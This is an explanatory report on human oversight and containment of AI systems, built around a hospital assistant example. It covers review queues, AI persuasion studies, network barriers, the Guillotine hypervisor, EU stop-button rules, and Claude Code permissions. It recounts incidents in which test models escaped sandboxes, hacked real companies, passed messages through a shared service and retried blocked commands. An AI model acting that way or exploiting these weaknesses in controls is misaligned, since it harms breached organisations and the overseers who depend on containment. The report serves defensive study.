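Suppose the hospital's assistant produces 10,000 messages a day, of which 10 are harmful. The filter (the classifier and its thresholds) catches 95% of the harmful messages, so it misses one every two days on average. It also wrongly holds 1% of the harmless messages. In total, it holds about 109 messages a day, 9.5 harmful and 99.9 harmless, so about 91% are held by mistake. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 3.6 hours a day.

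This happens because harmful messages are rare. There are 999 harmless messages for every harmful one, so even 1% of the harmless ones is about ten times as many as 95% of the harmful ones.

Even if the filter caught every harmful message, the reviewer would still have to check 110 held messages, about 91% of them harmless. Reducing wrongful holds would help much more. If the filter wrongly held only 0.05% of harmless messages, it would hold about 5 of them along with the 9.5 harmful ones, and the reviewer could finish in half an hour. Anthropic's figures suggest that a rate this low is possible, although on very different traffic. The hospital couldn't achieve this result just by raising the threshold for holding a message, because that would also let more harmful messages through.

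The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic's probe passes its doubtful cases to another program rather than a person. A person checking 5.5% of the hospital's messages would have to read 550 a day, which would take more than 18 hours.

### The reviewer's attention and expertise

A reviewer who released all 109 held messages without reading them would be right 91% of the time. After an hour of harmless messages, a reviewer reasonably expects the next one to be harmless too, and reading it carefully starts to feel like a waste of time. The supervisor may not notice, because careful and careless reviewers both release nearly everything. People who approve an agent's actions can become careless in the same way.

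A supervisor can plant test messages with known errors in the queue and see what share the reviewer stops. Planting five a day would give 100 results after 20 working days. The tests would also raise the harmful share of the queue from about 9% to 13%.

Even an attentive reviewer may not know enough to judge a message. The senior pharmacist would spot the methotrexate error but might not be able to tell whether code from the assistant is safe. The network engineer could judge the code but might miss the dosing error. Two minutes may also be too short to check a dose against a patient's kidney function and other drugs. A reviewer who can't check a claim has to go by how convincing it sounds, and language models are good at sounding convincing.

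### Persuasion by the text under review

People have worried for decades that a confined AI might talk its guard into releasing it. In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, played the AI in text chats with volunteers who had said they would never let it out, and some of them let it out anyway. He didn't publish the conversations, so these "AI box" role-plays are part of the field's informal history and are little evidence of how persuasive AI systems are.

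*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on that question. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat. They chatted with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, or, as a control, with an AI about something non-political. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

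The human persuaders had strong incentives, as the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
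| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control, professional canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

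The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the elite debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about the debaters' length and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and whether the claims were true didn't seem to matter much. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims their partner made had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

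When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to protect a hospital, because a reviewer decides within minutes and can't recall a message after a pharmacy has acted on it.

Reviewing a held message differs from these conversations. The reviewer knows that an AI wrote the text, is looking for errors, and doesn't chat with the system for fifteen minutes. The AI in the experiments also had explicit instructions to persuade. So the results show that current models can be very persuasive in conversation, but we can't use them to estimate how often a reviewer would release a harmful message. Knowing that an AI wrote the text may not help much, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labeling messages as AI-written didn't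 make them less persuasive.

The results do suggest what a reviewer should see. The hospital could show the pharmacist the message and the patient's record, but not the assistant's reasons for sending the message. It could also keep the messages short. That would probably remove much of the AI's advantage, although the limited version in the experiments was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

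### Limiting the effect of one reviewer's mistake

The hospital could add a second reviewer. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the harmful messages in the queue. One reviewer would release 1.9 of the 9.5 each day. If the hospital requires both to approve a message and their mistakes are independent, they would release about 0.4. But if the same convincing text misleads both reviewers each time, the figure stays at 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that, in software, a probe and a classifier worked better together than two classifiers did, apparently because their errors overlapped less. The second reviewer should therefore have a different background from the first, and shouldn't see the first one's decision before making their own. A second review would take up to 3.6 more hours a day, and it wouldn't catch harmful messages that the filter never held.

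Rotating reviewers helps them stay attentive. Four people could share the daily queue in shifts of less than an hour each. Rotation also reduces how much any one person reads from the same system, which could matter if persuasion builds up with repeated exposure, a question Hackenburg and colleagues leave open. But someone who reads only a quarter of each day's queue is less likely to notice a pattern spread over several weeks, such as a code in the wording of stock queries, so somebody still has to look through the full log.

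The hospital can also give reviewing and control of the restrictions to different people. The reviewer could release or block the message on the screen, but only the engineer, who wouldn't normally read the messages, could change the filter's thresholds or let messages skip the queue. A system that persuaded the reviewer would then get only that message released and would have to persuade the reviewer again for the next one. This is probably the most dependable of the three measures, since it still works when the reviewer is tired or easily persuaded.

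It doesn't make a single mistake harmless, as the methotrexate order shows. A reviewer who has come to trust the assistant may also tell the engineer that the filter is too strict, so the engineer should base any loosening on evidence such as the results of planted tests and error reports from pharmacies. Tightening doesn't need the same caution. A reviewer who sees something alarming should be able to stop all outgoing messages without asking anyone first.

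## Disconnecting a system or narrowing its connections

When a reviewer presses a button to stop all of the assistant's outgoing messages, the button might cut the power to a server, or it might only change one line in the settings of a firewall, the device or software that decides which network traffic may pass. Such barriers differ in what they still let through, who can undo them, and what happens when they break. A barrier fails closed if a fault blocks the channel and fails open if a fault leaves it usable. Failing open is worse for safety because everything appears to work, so nobody has a reason to check.

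### Switching off and unplugging

Switching off the server is the strictest barrier. A machine without power can't send anything, and a fault in the power supply also leaves it off, so this barrier fails closed. It can be easy to reverse, though, because many servers have a separate management connection that lets an administrator turn them back on from another building. If a vendor runs the model in its own data centre, the hospital can cut its link to the vendor, but only the vendor can switch off the server.

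Switching off a system does not undo what it has already sent or started elsewhere. The methotrexate order would still be in the pharmacy's queue, and a program the assistant had started on another machine would keep running. Cutting the power also erases the server's working memory, which might have shown an investigator what the assistant was doing.

Physical isolation, or an air gap, keeps the machine running but removes all its network connections, including wireless ones. Staff could still read the assistant's answers on a screen attached to the server, so they would carry information out in their heads, in their notes and on any memory stick they plugged in. Reconnecting the machine requires someone in the room with a cable, which protects against remote tampering but not against carelessness. A technician who plugs in a laptop with its own mobile connection removes the air gap, perhaps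 without realising it. Yampolskiy's fan signals could also cross an air gap, but only to a receiver close enough to detect them.

### One-way links

A one-way link, or data diode, has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, typically a light source and a light sensor joined by one optical fibre. The receiving end has nothing that emits light, so no change of settings can send data backwards, and reversing the link requires different hardware.

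A one-way link into the assistant could bring it each pharmacy's current stock list while giving it no way to reply. This would replace most of the assistant's stock queries, but the assistant couldn't pass on a changed prescription. A one-way link out could copy the assistant's logs to a machine that the assistant can't tamper with. Because that link carries data out, the receiving machine needs a barrier of its own.

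A broken diode normally passes nothing, so it fails closed. But the sender never gets an acknowledgement that data arrived, so a fault can go unnoticed and the assistant might go on quoting last week's stock list. An inward link also doesn't check incoming data, which could include errors or hostile instructions.

### Networks closed by default

Most organisations need traffic in both directions, so they use a network closed by default, in which the firewall blocks every outgoing connection unless a rule permits it. With no such rules, this lets out as little as an air gap does. But an administrator can open it from a desk in seconds, and so can any person or program that obtains the administrator's credentials. An overly broad rule can also let out traffic that should be blocked.

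Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, one result of a security drive that began in April 2026. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because it had so many of its own AI agents working inside the company.

An allowlist adds exceptions to a disconnection. If the hospital's allowlist contains twelve pharmacies, the assistant can send anything to those twelve and nothing to anyone else. The methotrexate order would go through because the pharmacy is on the list. An allowlist can name programs instead of destinations. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a list of approved software for the company's devices, which helps block less sophisticated malware.

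An allowlist can permit more than it appears to, because a permitted destination may have connections of its own. If a pharmacy's computer automatically forwards messages to a wholesaler, the assistant can reach the wholesaler too. To know what an allowlist permits, the engineer has to find out what each entry can reach, and what it could reach if someone took control of it. In 2026, OpenAI had an allowlist whose only entry had a route to the internet.

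### Caps on outgoing bandwidth

The loosest barrier limits how fast data can leave. Anthropic introduced such a limit in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections it activated when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections and described activating them as a precaution.

The cap protects the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anybody who stole them could run the model on their own computers without Anthropic's restrictions. The weights are very large, so Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold them. To avoid causing unusual traffic, which security systems can detect and block, a thief would have to copy the weights so slowly that it would take a long time, and may be caught before finishing.

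Anthropic gives no figure for its cap. If it were 1 megabit (one million bits) a second, a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) would take 8 million seconds to send, or about 93 days. A 1,000-byte message (8,000 bits) would take 8 milliseconds, and the 62-character methotrexate order would take about half a millisecond.

| What leaves | At 1 megabit a second | At 1 kilobit a second |
|---|---|---|
| The methotrexate order (62 bytes) | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds |
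| A 1,000-byte message | 8 milliseconds | 8 seconds |
| Weights of 100 gigabytes | 9 days | 25 years |
| Weights of 1 terabyte | 93 days | 254 years |

A bandwidth cap slows the theft of weights but does little to delay a harmful sentence, even if the cap is made a thousand times tighter. At 1 megabit a second, 3.6 million pages of plain text can still leave every day. To make a 1,000-byte message take an hour to send, the hospital would have to cap the link at about 2 bits a second, which would limit the assistant to 24 such messages a day.

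Even for weights, the 93 days help only if somebody is watching for the theft. The cap also has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out of the building, since ten separate routes at 1 megabit a second each would reduce the time to about nine days. If someone removes the cap, or it fails and lets all traffic through, an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry the terabyte in 13 minutes. Anthropic therefore has other controls on the weights. For example, an employee who needs access has to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

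Anthropic called its cap on outgoing data preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an intruder who had otherwise seriously compromised its systems. Anthropic said the work had already been useful because setting limits required it to learn what data leaves its systems and why. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and saw the cap as a step toward that.

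### Guillotine

A supervisor could combine several of these barriers in one machine and switch between them as needed. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a design for this in *Guillotine*. Guillotine is a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs other programs in isolation and controls their access to the hardware. The paper doesn't report a working machine, so nobody knows yet how much the design would cost or slow a model down.

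Ordinary hypervisors share a processor with the programs they supervise, and this sharing can have small effects that reveal what the hypervisor is doing. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate processor cores, with no wiring from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. The model's cores also can't operate a network card or disk. To send something, the model writes a request into shared memory and signals the hypervisor. The hypervisor reads the request and, if it looks reasonable, operates the device itself and puts the result in the shared memory. The hypervisor can also pause the model's cores, read their memory or cut their power.

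The human operators can choose from six levels of isolation:

| Level | What it cuts off | What it takes to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing beyond the usual checks on each request | – |
| Probation | Whichever inputs or outputs the operators choose; they can also add logging | A change of settings |
| Severed | All inputs and outputs, but the model's cores stay on so that people can examine them | A change of settings |
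| Offline | All power to the model and the hypervisor, with network and power cables disconnected | Reconnecting the cables |
| Decapitation | The same, with the cables damaged | Replacing the cables |
| Immolation | Everything: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware | A new installation |

For the hospital, "severed" would be the most useful of these in an emergency. It stops the assistant's messages as reliably as pulling out the cable, but it preserves the working memory and lets the engineer test the assistant with simulated pharmacies. The assistant could still mislead or persuade the engineer, who would be reading its text.

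The software can move the system to a stricter level by itself but never to a looser one. Seven administrators can do either from a control console, with five votes needed to loosen and three to tighten. Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers in case a model manipulates some of the administrators. If it has four on its side, they are one vote short of loosening anything, and the other three can still tighten. With a fifth, the model would control both decisions, because the remaining two would be too few to tighten.

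The paper makes no exception for the destructive levels, so three administrators could also vote to burn down the data centre. Three seems too few for an irreversible step, but it is too many for a hospital that only wants to pause some messages, because a mistaken pause there does little harm.

Guillotine is designed to fail closed. The console and the hypervisor regularly send each other a signal, and the system goes offline if either stops receiving the other's signal or if the hypervisor detects an error in itself. This is sensible for a system that might be extremely dangerous, but in a hospital one loose cable could make the assistant unavailable in every ward.

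The levels help only if somebody decides to use them. The design includes a misbehaviour detector but treats it as a black box, so recognising misbehaviour remains a separate problem. Mickens and colleagues sketch some options, such as filtering a model's outputs or intervening in its internal computations.

### Stop functions required by law

Mickens and colleagues want regulators to make the riskiest models run on hardware like Guillotine. Current law requires much less, although it has mandated an emergency stop in one industry for years.

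In algorithmic trading, software places orders on financial markets without a person deciding on each one. Since January 2018, Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade this way to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues they use. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can withdraw one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be able at all times to contact someone who does.

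Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, and a firm that leaves the faulty algorithm running will soon have new orders to cancel. A companion regulation, 2017/584, therefore also gives trading venues a kill function and the power to suspend a firm's access. A venue can use its kill function when, for example, a firm can't delete its own orders and asks for help. The hospital could copy this arrangement by agreeing with each pharmacy that either side can block the assistant's messages. The pharmacy could then still block them if the hospital's own controls failed.

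More generally, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because an abrupt stop can itself do harm. If the assistant is halfway through telling two pharmacies about a new dose, cutting the link may leave one of them with the old dose.

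Article 14 doesn't explicitly require the stop to work on a system that fails to cooperate. A button that only sends the software a request to finish might satisfy it, although that wouldn't disconnect the system. The duty also doesn't apply yet. It was to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review that month, the duty will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

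### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their models had reached real organisations from test environments that should have been sealed. OpenAI's case was the most serious, and the only one in which models broke through an existing barrier.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it ran them without the safeguards of its public products. OpenAI (2026) said that the tests took place in "a highly isolated environment". The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions. The sandboxes were permitted to connect only to an internal service that supplied software packages. That service had internet access so that it could download the packages. The models found previously unknown flaws in the service and reached the internet through it.

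In July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also used four accounts on other services. Inside OpenAI, they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data.

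The barrier had failed weeks before anybody treated the problem as a containment failure. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant that was. They repaired the package service, and testing resumed. By July 8, the models had found another way out. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as showing that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them.

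The models also used the package service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone. Guillotine's rule against this kind of cooperation makes one Guillotine machine refuse connections from another. But the rule covers only direct connections, and these models communicated through a third machine they all had permission to use. The hospital would have the same problem if two of its AI systems could write to a shared folder.

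OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage. It paused some training and changed several of its controls:

- **Network isolation.** It built new controls meant to ensure that an intruder who takes over one program or supporting service can't reach the internet from there without defeating something else as well.
- **Monitoring.** Software now has to read the models' written reasoning whenever OpenAI trains or tests its more capable models with tools. These monitors weren't running on the tests in question. OpenAI later found that its current ones would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.
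- **Pausing.** When the most severe alerts come in, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The pause rule sets the right default, because uncertainty now leads to a stop. But half an hour is a long time to leave a channel open. Even under a cap of 1 megabit a second, a system could send 225 megabytes in that time, or about 75,000 pages of text. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut systems down automatically.

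### The tests run by Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic published the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Out of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online, Anthropic found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, affecting three organisations in total. The tests used an environment from Irregular, an Israeli company that examines the security of AI systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

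Claude therefore assumed the real systems it found were part of the exercise. Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a real company with the same name as a fictional target. The model obtained credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The registry's own security systems removed the software, which disconnecting the model after publication wouldn't have done. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that it was real and stopped.

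The earliest incidents date from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic hadn't either, partly because it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare, since a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

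Meta and Google had similar problems with Irregular's tests. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported from unnamed sources that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the company's internal systems. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Google said that Gemini stopped each time once it identified the company as real. Irregular had told Google about the breaches at the end of July. Google made sure the three companies knew but saw no need to tell the public because the model had done no damage.

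The changes reported after the Meta and Google cases were mostly on Irregular's side. Google said that it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's processes, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that the company had fixed all known issues on its end weeks earlier, but outsiders can check little in either company's statement.

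Anthropic said it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23 and later restarted them with a classifier that detects escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks these actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its security drive in the spring had closed its own clusters by default but had overlooked tests, especially those that other companies ran.

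It now asks outside testers to follow similar rules. The test environment should connect only to the interface through which the model runs, and testers should confirm this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, and make sure that the task has a solution, because models that can't find one tend to search more widely. OpenAI's experience supports this last rule, since 93% of the tasks its models discussed in their messages during the incident were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

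Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the unknown flaw in OpenAI's case. These two kinds of failure need different remedies. Checking that the connection was closed would have exposed the errors in Irregular's tests. The hospital's engineer can run the same check by trying to send a harmless message from the assistant's server after every change to the network. But in OpenAI's case, that check would have found no direct connection to the internet. Once the first barrier had failed, only a second barrier behind the package service, or somebody watching the traffic, could have contained the models.

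In Irregular's tests, telling Claude it was offline also contributed to the problem, because a model that believes this has a reason to assume a real company is fictional. Anthropic now recommends phrasing such a boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim about the environment. The instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

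## Permission rules and how they differ from a disconnect

OpenAI and Irregular wanted to keep models off the internet altogether. Permission rules let an AI agent use its connections for some purposes and require it to ask first for others, which is what most people who run one want. The best-documented examples come from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which need wide access to a programmer's computer.

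### One request from start to finish

Suppose the hospital's network engineer uses Claude Code to fix the program that formats pharmacy messages. The model, Claude, has edited a file and needs to run the program's tests. It can't run them directly, so it sends the command "npm test" to Claude Code, the software around the model, which decides whether to run it.

Claude Code first classifies each action. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands on a built-in list of harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder, run without a permission prompt. Running tests isn't on the list because it executes code. Claude Code also shows a person a prompt when it can't fully analyse a command, and always does so for commands longer than 10,000 characters.

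Next, Claude Code compares the request with three kinds of rule. Deny rules block an action, ask rules send it to a person, and allow rules let it through. The software checks them in that order and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. Suppose the hospital's assistant worked the same way, with an allow rule for stock queries and a deny rule for any message that names a patient. A stock query that names a patient matches both, so the software would block it. The strictest matching rule always applies, but this means nobody can write a narrow exception to a broad ban. Users can also add a script that runs before the rules. According to Anthropic, the script can refuse a request, but if it approves one, the deny and ask rules still apply.

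No rule covers "npm test" yet, so the engineer sees a prompt with the command and a short description ("Run the test suite"). The main choices are to approve the command once, to approve it and not be asked again about commands of this kind, or to refuse it. The second choice saves an allow rule that applies to every later session in the same project until someone deletes it. For file edits, the second choice lasts only until the session ends. Claude Code offers a lasting approval only if the prompt can show everything the approval would permit.

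A lasting approval can still cover more than the engineer has in mind. The rule permits whatever the project's tests do next month, and by then Claude may have rewritten them.

If the engineer refuses and types a reason, Claude receives the reason and carries on with the task. If the engineer refuses without giving a reason, Claude normally stops until the engineer gives a new instruction.

The software should also log the request. A useful entry would give the exact action, its result, and the rule or person that allowed it. Manheim and Homewood point out that auditing logs for past errors works only if the audit can identify what happened. The software that ran the action therefore has to write the entries, because an agent's own summary may leave things out.

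The engineer can revoke a permission while Claude is working, and the change applies from its next action. In older versions of Claude Code, the change took effect only after Claude finished its turn, so Claude could go on for a long time with something the engineer wanted to stop.

Claude Code enforces the permission rules, not the model. Instructions to Claude influence what it tries to do, but they don't change what Claude Code permits. A rule about a command can still fail, because it compares text and there is usually more than one way to start the same program. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends adding a sandbox for limits that must hold.

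### Schulman's stricter approval

The engineer can approve the test run with one key, without understanding it. Schulman wanted a system that would also make sure, before any consequential action, that a person understood the reasons for it and its benefits and drawbacks. The system might have to teach the person some background first, and even quiz them to check that they had followed.

Schulman gave a transaction above a certain value and something that seriously affects a person, such as firing them, as examples of consequential actions. At the hospital, changing a dose would qualify but querying stock wouldn't. He thought people could start on this straight away, since an assistant that asks before it spends money or hands over a password already gives some protection against phishing.

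A quiz could have caught the methotrexate order. A pharmacist can press "approve" without noticing the words "once a day", but it's hard to answer "How often will the patient take this drug?" without reading the order.

In Schulman's version, the AI does the teaching, so an assistant that wrongly believes daily methotrexate is correct will teach the pharmacist a mistaken reason and then test whether she remembers it. Persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a system that can supply many claims will often win the argument, whether or not the claims are true. The hospital would do better to write the questions itself and have the pharmacist answer them from the patient's record. This changes Schulman's proposal, because the pharmacist then checks the action against independent facts and may never hear the system's reasons. For a decision like firing someone, there is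 no record to look up, so the system's reasons matter more and the risk of being taught a mistaken one is harder to avoid.

Schulman named two drawbacks. The first is that there would be a lot of pressure to drop the requirement, because it slows things down. The second, which he considered more serious, is that once regulators are involved, they would come under pressure to stop AI systems from doing things they ought to be able to do. He compared this to the New York subway, which still has conductors because, he said, their union lobbied for them. If every occupation did the same, people would lose many of the benefits of AI. The second drawback depends on who defines "consequential". A hospital can limit its list to dose changes, but a law that covered every kind of job would give each profession a reason to get its own work added.

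### Habitual approval

The pressure to drop approvals is already visible in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual requests. This shows that they do read some things before agreeing. But people reject plans for many reasons, including preferring a different approach, so the 39% is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

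Anthropic got better evidence from a controlled study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

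The testers had less to lose in a test environment than programmers do on their own systems, so people may do better than 13.6% in practice. The low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline, since they were just as low at the start, although the testers who saw more than 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. Anthropic also published these results in a post announcing that it would replace most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in manual approval looking bad.

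If the decline is real, every unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less effective. A pharmacist who has approved 60 stock queries in a morning is less able to judge a methotrexate order carefully. An allow rule for stock queries would save her time and protect her attention.

Claude Code users have been reducing their permission prompts in a riskier way. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Many of these rules permit any program written in a particular language, which in practice means almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

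### Automatic approval

A sandbox can safely reduce permission prompts, because an agent that can't reach anything important doesn't need to ask about each step. But somebody has to configure the sandbox for every new capability, and Anthropic notes that tasks that need network access break the isolation. For work that can't stay inside a sandbox, Anthropic built "auto mode", in which a classifier handles most approvals in place of the user.

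Actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without a check. Everything else goes to the classifier, which first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking. Anything flagged gets a slower check in which the classifier reasons about the action. In both checks, the classifier sees the user's messages and the actions Claude requests, but not Claude's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that Claude couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision.

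This gets rid of most interruptions. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first check blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second reduced that to 0.4%. Even these refusals rarely need a person, because each comes with an instruction for Claude to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The early version let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history.

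In the later study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands, barely more than auto mode's classifier blocked alone.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model did the grading. In tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

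Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its Claude Code plans in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That recommendation fits the figures, since the testers did badly at reviewing one dangerous request among dozens of routine ones. A hospital pharmacist who is asked about three dose changes a day has a much easier task.

### An instruction, a gate and a cable

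The hospital could restrict prescription changes with permission rules or a disconnect. One permission rule is a line in the assistant's instructions, "Do not change a prescription without a pharmacist's approval." Another is an approval gate, software outside the model that holds each change until a pharmacist approves it. For a disconnect, the engineer would unplug the cable to the pharmacy network.

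| | Written instruction | Approval gate | Unplugged cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it? | The model | Software outside the model, and the person who approves | Nobody needs to; there is no connection |
| What if the system ignores it? | The message goes out | The message waits | Nothing goes out by that route |
| What if no one is watching? | Nobody notices a breach | The message keeps waiting, if the gate is set up that way | The route stays closed |
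| How finely can you set it? | As finely as words allow | By action, recipient, amount or time | On or off |
| How easily can you reverse it? | By editing a sentence | With one click, for as long as the approval lasts | By plugging the cable back in |

The instruction and the gate can have the same wording, but they behave differently when the assistant doesn't cooperate. With only the instruction, the assistant still has a working connection and can send the message anyway.

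Until a person approves a request, the gate blocks it as completely as a disconnected cable would, provided the gate controls the only route to the pharmacies and the assistant can't change the gate's settings or approve its own requests. Under those conditions, the assistant can send the methotrexate order to the gate a hundred times and the pharmacy will receive nothing until a person approves it.

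The gate lets through whatever the pharmacist has approved, whether that is a single message or a whole category. If she approves "dose changes for this patient" for a week, the gate will pass a fatal order on the sixth day without showing it to her. The hospital's protection therefore falls between that of a disconnected cable and that of an instruction, depending on how broad the approvals are and how carefully people give them.

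The gate also needs a safe default for when nobody responds. If it releases any message that nobody has answered within an hour, messages will go out unreviewed every night. Claude Code's auto mode has a sensible rule for jobs that run with nobody present. The software ends the job once Claude's requests have been refused often enough that it would normally bring in the user.

Models sometimes keep trying after a command is blocked. In Codex's Auto-review feature, a second model judges certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox. If it blocks one, it tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again, and in 0.3% it took advantage of a badly configured Auto-review. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get past it. Repeating a blocked request does no harm if the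 check works properly, but if the agent had only been instructed not to run the command, nothing would stop the second attempt.

Unplugging the cable is the only one of the three that needs neither the model's cooperation nor a person's judgement. It also stops the stock queries. Anyone who can reach the cable can plug it back in, whereas administrators can lock some permission rules. The University of Vermont tells its staff that when an administrator sets a deny rule in Claude Code, users can't lift it, but they can loosen some of the sandbox's limits on reading files. So a supervisor has to check separately what the system can bypass and what its users can change.

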